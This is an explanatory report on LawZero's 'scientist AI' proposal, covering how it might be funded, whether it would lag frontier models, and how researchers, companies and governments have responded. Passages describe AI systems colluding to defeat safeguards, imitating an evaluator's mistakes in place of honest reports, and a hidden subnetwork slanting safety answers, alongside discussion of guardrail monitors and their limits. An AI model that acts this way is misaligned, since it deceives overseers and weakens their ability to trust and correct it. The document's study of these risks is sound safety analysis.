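Suppose the programme costs $5 billion and is worth $2 billion to each of ten countries. No country would pay for it alone. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $0.5 billion and gains $1.5 billion overall. But a country that expects the other nine to go ahead without it can save its $0.5 billion and still get the benefit. If enough governments reason this way, nobody builds the model.

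Benefits that go only to contributors make this less likely, and they feature heavily in the September announcement. LawZero will open an office in Berlin, and two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will help it set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The ministers talk about good jobs and technological sovereignty as well as safety. Offering such benefits is probably a better way to raise money than appealing to the good of humanity. It could become a problem if every new member wanted its own data centre, because a large training run works best with all the chips in one place.

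### A shared laboratory

Governments could instead create a permanent international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, and its budget is well over a billion Swiss francs a year. A laboratory with that budget could pay for a full-scale scientist AI within a few years. It would also have a steady income, which it would need because AI models soon go out of date.

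The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949, twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and its first accelerator started in 1957. A scientist AI that also took eight years would probably miss most of its deadlines. Canada and Germany went from an alliance to funding in nine months, but they were funding an organisation that already existed. Adding members to that arrangement looks quicker than negotiating a new institution.

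CERN also had no commercial rivals, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results. A laboratory for scientist AI would need stricter rules on access, because outsiders could turn a published predictor into an agent. Its members would have to agree on who could use the model, a question particle physicists never had to settle about their accelerators.

A laboratory might not have to build its own data centre. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which it compared to CERN. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, enough to finish the example's full-size training run in about five weeks. Companies and other researchers will want those chips too, so governments would have to give scientist AI priority.

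### A company as partner

LawZero might achieve more by working with companies that already build models. Catherine Saine told Patriquin that LawZero could team up with companies including Cohere to build its method into their models. Cohere already employs engineers and pays for training runs, so the partners would need money only to add the method.

Cohere, however, is small for this purpose. Patriquin puts its value at $6.8 billion, so a $2 billion training run would cost nearly 30% of that. Its investors would be unlikely to risk so much on an untested method. Cohere could more plausibly fine-tune one of its models and sell the result to banks or governments that care about reliability.

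The biggest companies could pay for the full design without much trouble. For Anthropic, $2 billion would be about 2.5% of the $81.3 billion it raised in its share sale. Whether such a company invests will depend much more on competition than on the price.

### Paying for a model that is behind

Wiblin reports that critics of the plan argue scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI advances so fast and costs so much to match. On this view, public money would buy a model a generation behind the frontier.

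LawZero's budget supports this. The CAN$200 million left for computing in the example with 100 staff would buy about 10²⁶ operations over four years. If LawZero used nine tenths of those on experiments and failed runs, its largest successful run could use about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took. LawZero's model should be better than GPT-4, because developers have since learned to get more out of each operation, but it would be well behind the best models of 2026.

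The same progress makes older levels of performance cheaper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs $2 billion of computing today would need $250 million in two years. A coalition of governments could afford that if its engineers knew the methods that companies now keep secret, but the companies would have had those two years to build something better.

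LawZero doesn't need to catch up to demonstrate the idea, because its planned comparisons can use small models. At $17,000 each, a thousand small training runs would cost $17 million. LawZero could afford them even if scientist AI took five times as much computation, so it has enough money to find out, at least at small scale, whether the idea deserves more funding.

Lagging in capability matters more for a guardrail, which Bengio says must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. By that standard, a cheap guardrail is useful for raising money but is not yet a safeguard against the most capable agents.

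A guardrail made by fine-tuning an open model for a few million dollars could still be enough to catch everyday harms that a weaker model can recognise, such as deleted records. But its quality depends on companies continuing to give away strong models. If they stopped, LawZero would have to keep using an ageing model or pay to develop its own.

Judging the newest agents on hard technical work requires a model closer to the frontier. The cheapest way to get one would be for a company to let LawZero fine-tune its latest model, which might cost a few million dollars in computing instead of billions. A government could make such access a condition of selling the model. But the resulting guardrail would lack the guarantee, and it could share the blind spots and any hidden goals of the agent it was checking.

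Keeping up with the frontier is also a recurring expense. If a frontier-scale scientist AI cost $1 billion this year, and the cost kept rising 2.4-fold a year as it has in the past, training a new one each year would cost about $9 billion over three years. Fine-tuning someone else's newest model three times might cost less than $20 million in computing, even with higher prices and some failed attempts. Canada and Germany's money could pay for a fine-tuned monitor for years, but a monitor with a guarantee would need a budget that grows every year, which no government has offered.

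## How researchers, companies and governments have responded

Scientist AI has attracted public money, a prominent board and a fair amount of technical interest, but few people outside LawZero have endorsed all of Bengio's plan. A government can fund the research without expecting it to replace agents, and company leaders who agree with Bengio about the danger may not want his solution. In January, Bengio admitted to Goldman that his optimism is uncommon even among people who work on catastrophic risks from AI.

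### First reactions to the 2025 paper

Bengio and colleagues announced the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter found the direction exciting but didn't think it gave any assurance of safety. They thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, and that its safeguards would fail against superhuman abilities. For example, they thought that asking for a prediction on the assumption that nobody will see it would not help if AI systems colluded.

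The same commenter doubted that a single best solution to the training problem would settle every answer, because several models of the world might fit the data and still disagree about things people don't know. A superintelligent AI could choose between them without anyone being able to tell. In the design, the predictor is supposed to average over such models, which would leave it nothing to choose. But a neural network only approximates that average, so the objection still applies to any choices the approximation leaves open.

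Someone who appears to have worked on the paper replied that an AI trained for years to raise a company's share price, with feedback every second, would almost certainly become a powerful agent. They thought this was much less likely for an AI whose developers score only its outputs, but conceded that it could happen by accident. The critic agreed that the paper's proposals push AI away from agency, so the two disagreed mainly about how far.

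Another commenter pointed out that a less agentic method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power might bring agency back. For example, if scientist AI's training produced a tenth as much agency per unit of computing power, but needed 20 times as much computing power to make the system equally good at finding cancer treatments, the system would end up with twice as much agency as one trained by the more agentic method. These numbers are invented, and the commenter thought it might take experiments to find the real ones. LawZero's planned comparisons of equally large models would at least show how much ability a model loses under the new training.

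### Whether the predictor would report what it knows

The main technical doubt is that an AI may know something and still not report it. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback during training is correct. They say their results also apply to scientist AI. Ward also co-wrote LawZero's 2026 safety paper, so the warning comes partly from a contributor to LawZero's research.

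In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct by training on 10,000 pieces of code, all of which a human engineer has labelled correctly. An AI that reports whether the code is correct gets a perfect score, but so does an AI that predicts what the engineer would say. Training doesn't favour either one, and they will disagree about code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to see.

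Now suppose the engineer always misses one kind of bug and therefore mislabels 100 pieces of code. The honest AI scores 9,900, while the AI that predicts the engineer still scores 10,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible in training will imitate the evaluator.

Scientist AI has a good answer to the problem of the engineer's mistakes. Contextualization would record only that the engineer called the code correct, so the predictor could learn that the engineer misses a certain bug without repeating the mistake. Bengio and colleagues also require the system to estimate the probability that each claim someone makes is true. It would learn how to express facts from proofs and program outputs, and would then have to apply this to subjects such as psychology, where nearly all the data are things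 people have said.

The case where the engineer makes no mistakes is harder. The predictor's probability for "this code is correct" might be its probability that a careful expert would call the code correct. The two agree on almost everything anyone can check. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the literal meaning because that meaning explains the data more simply, but they have not yet tested this assumption.

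The theorem does not show that they are wrong, because it covers training that favors no system over equally capable ones, and scientist AI's training should favor simple, consistent explanations. The theorem also rules out only certainty, and Bengio promises a high probability. But it means that scientist AI's honesty depends heavily on favoring simple explanations, because correct feedback alone is not enough.

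Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his method does not completely solve the problem of finding out what a neural network believes. In the usual version of the problem, nobody knows what the network's internal variables mean, so nobody knows where to look for its beliefs. Scientist AI would express its hidden variables in ordinary language, so people could ask about them directly. The network might still hold other beliefs that it can't put into words, but Bengio expects honest answers to questions in ordinary language.

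The 2026 paper considers a worse possibility, in which part of the network pursues its own goal and gives coherent explanations while slanting its answers about safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that this part would either show up in explanations that people can audit or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. They conclude that safety doesn't require a full solution to the problem. Their argument is convincing for disasters that require many wrong answers or a very large error. It is less convincing where one modest error is enough, such as an answer that slightly understates the risk of a reactor design and so gets the design approved.

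### Forecasts that affect what they predict

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a different problem, that a predictor's answers help cause the events they describe because people consult it in order to act on those answers.

Suppose savers ask how likely their bank is to fail. If the answer is below 20%, they leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the answer is 20% or higher, they rush to withdraw, and the chance of failure is 90%. Both 5% and 90% are then accurate answers. The paper proposes giving a set of answers in such cases instead of picking one.

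Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor forecast the effect of each possible answer, and that the program around it then choose an answer by explicit rules that people can audit. But someone has to write those rules, and people may want different ones. If an answer could affect whether a bank fails, for example, the bank's owners would want different rules from an investor who has bet on its failure.

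### Researchers who build on the idea, and researchers who doubt it

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would build on scientist AI if Bengio's design proves feasible. Engineer AI would design devices or programs and supply proofs that they are safe enough, and people would check the proofs without using AI. This could work well for a program with a precise specification. It would be much harder for a system that deals with people, because harm is essentially impossible to define mathematically in areas that involve human society, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours. For that reason, his own design relies on descriptions of harm in ordinary language.

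*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares ways of making AI safe and uses scientist AI as its only example of safety by design, because it is the most holistic framework of this kind that its authors know of. This is a reason to study the proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal would work.

In September, *AI Safety* discussed only the use of scientist AI as a guardrail on agents. Ball and colleagues are more sceptical of that role, and conclude from their theorems that a scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent.

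Some researchers doubt that a new design is needed. Goldman reports that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Someone who agrees with LeCun might still buy a predictor for its accuracy, but has little reason to pay extra for its safety.

Rob Wiblin takes a position in between. He told Bengio that Anthropic's current approach will more likely than not prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but that he would want the odds to be 90% or 99%. The value of scientist AI depends a lot on this estimate. An alternative that would prevent half of the failures reduces the risk by 20 percentage points if current methods have a 40% chance of failing, but by only half a point if they have a 1% chance. Bengio would develop scientist AI in either case, because he considers even a 1%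 chance of disaster unacceptable.

### Companies

Bengio told Goldman that many of the leaders he had spoken with across the major AI companies shared his concerns, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still believed they had to stay at the frontier. This is his own account of private conversations, and he did not name the leaders. Leaders who share his concerns may still prefer remedies other than scientist AI. This year, companies have paused training, improved their own monitors and asked for laws.

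NVIDIA has given LawZero more concrete help by donating computing resources. But NVIDIA sells chips to companies that build agents and would also sell them to anyone who built a predictor, so it can support LawZero without choosing between the two approaches. LawZero also hopes to partner with Cohere. That would involve more of a choice, since Cohere would have to change its own models, but Patriquin reports no commitment from the company.

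Companies could also adopt some of LawZero's ideas without becoming its customers. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, his staff would still be "opening champagne bottles".

### Governments, institutions and the press

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has given the clearest government endorsement. In June, he said LawZero was building AI to provide "oversight for the agentic systems" that frontier laboratories deploy around the world. Patriquin reports that Solomon has appeared at public events with Bengio and has said the government intends to collaborate with the organization. Canada and Germany have since promised LawZero money.

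Solomon's description fits the proposal to use scientist AI as a guardrail on agents, but not the proposal to replace them. He assumes that companies will keep deploying agents and that Canada can help make them safer. A government can easily support this, because a guardrail creates jobs at home and doesn't require banning anyone's product. His endorsement is so far only weak evidence that Canada would restrict agents or write an exception for predictors into a treaty.

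Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April that he had talked to at least a dozen governments in the past year. He thinks their biggest mistake is to imagine future AI as a slightly improved version of today's. A government that makes this mistake might well pay for a better monitor for today's agents, which already cause accidents, but would see little need for a pause. Bengio has changed people's minds mainly in long, almost one-on-one conversations, which is a slow way to persuade a government.

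United Nations University's *Beyond AGI* presents scientist AI as an alternative to agents. It says the 2025 paper calls on governments to require non-agentic AI in high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance. That paper's executive summary, however, only expresses the hope that policymakers will invest in safer paths.

The article also criticises the paper for lacking a detailed method and not fully addressing problems that require goal-directed behaviour. The 2026 paper and Bengio's plan for a predictor-based agent partly answer these criticisms.

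LawZero has also recruited well-known people to its board. Goldman reports that Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs it. The other members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Bengio. Eitel, Cuéllar and Harari may help LawZero win the trust of governments and donors, but they are not machine learning researchers, so their support is little evidence that the design works. Bengio wants the board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research, so that nobody turns it into "a tool of domination". Those decisions will affect who could get a copy of the predictor and build an agent from it.

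News coverage has described Scientist AI both as a monitor for agents and as an alternative to them, but has focused more on the monitor. TRT World's headline was about an AI that detects rogue systems, Digital Journal's headline presented another AI as the answer to AI that people can't govern, and Patriquin writes mostly about guardrails. Goldman, by contrast, mainly describes an AI that would understand the world instead of acting in it. The emphasis on monitoring matches LawZero's own account of its immediate goal.
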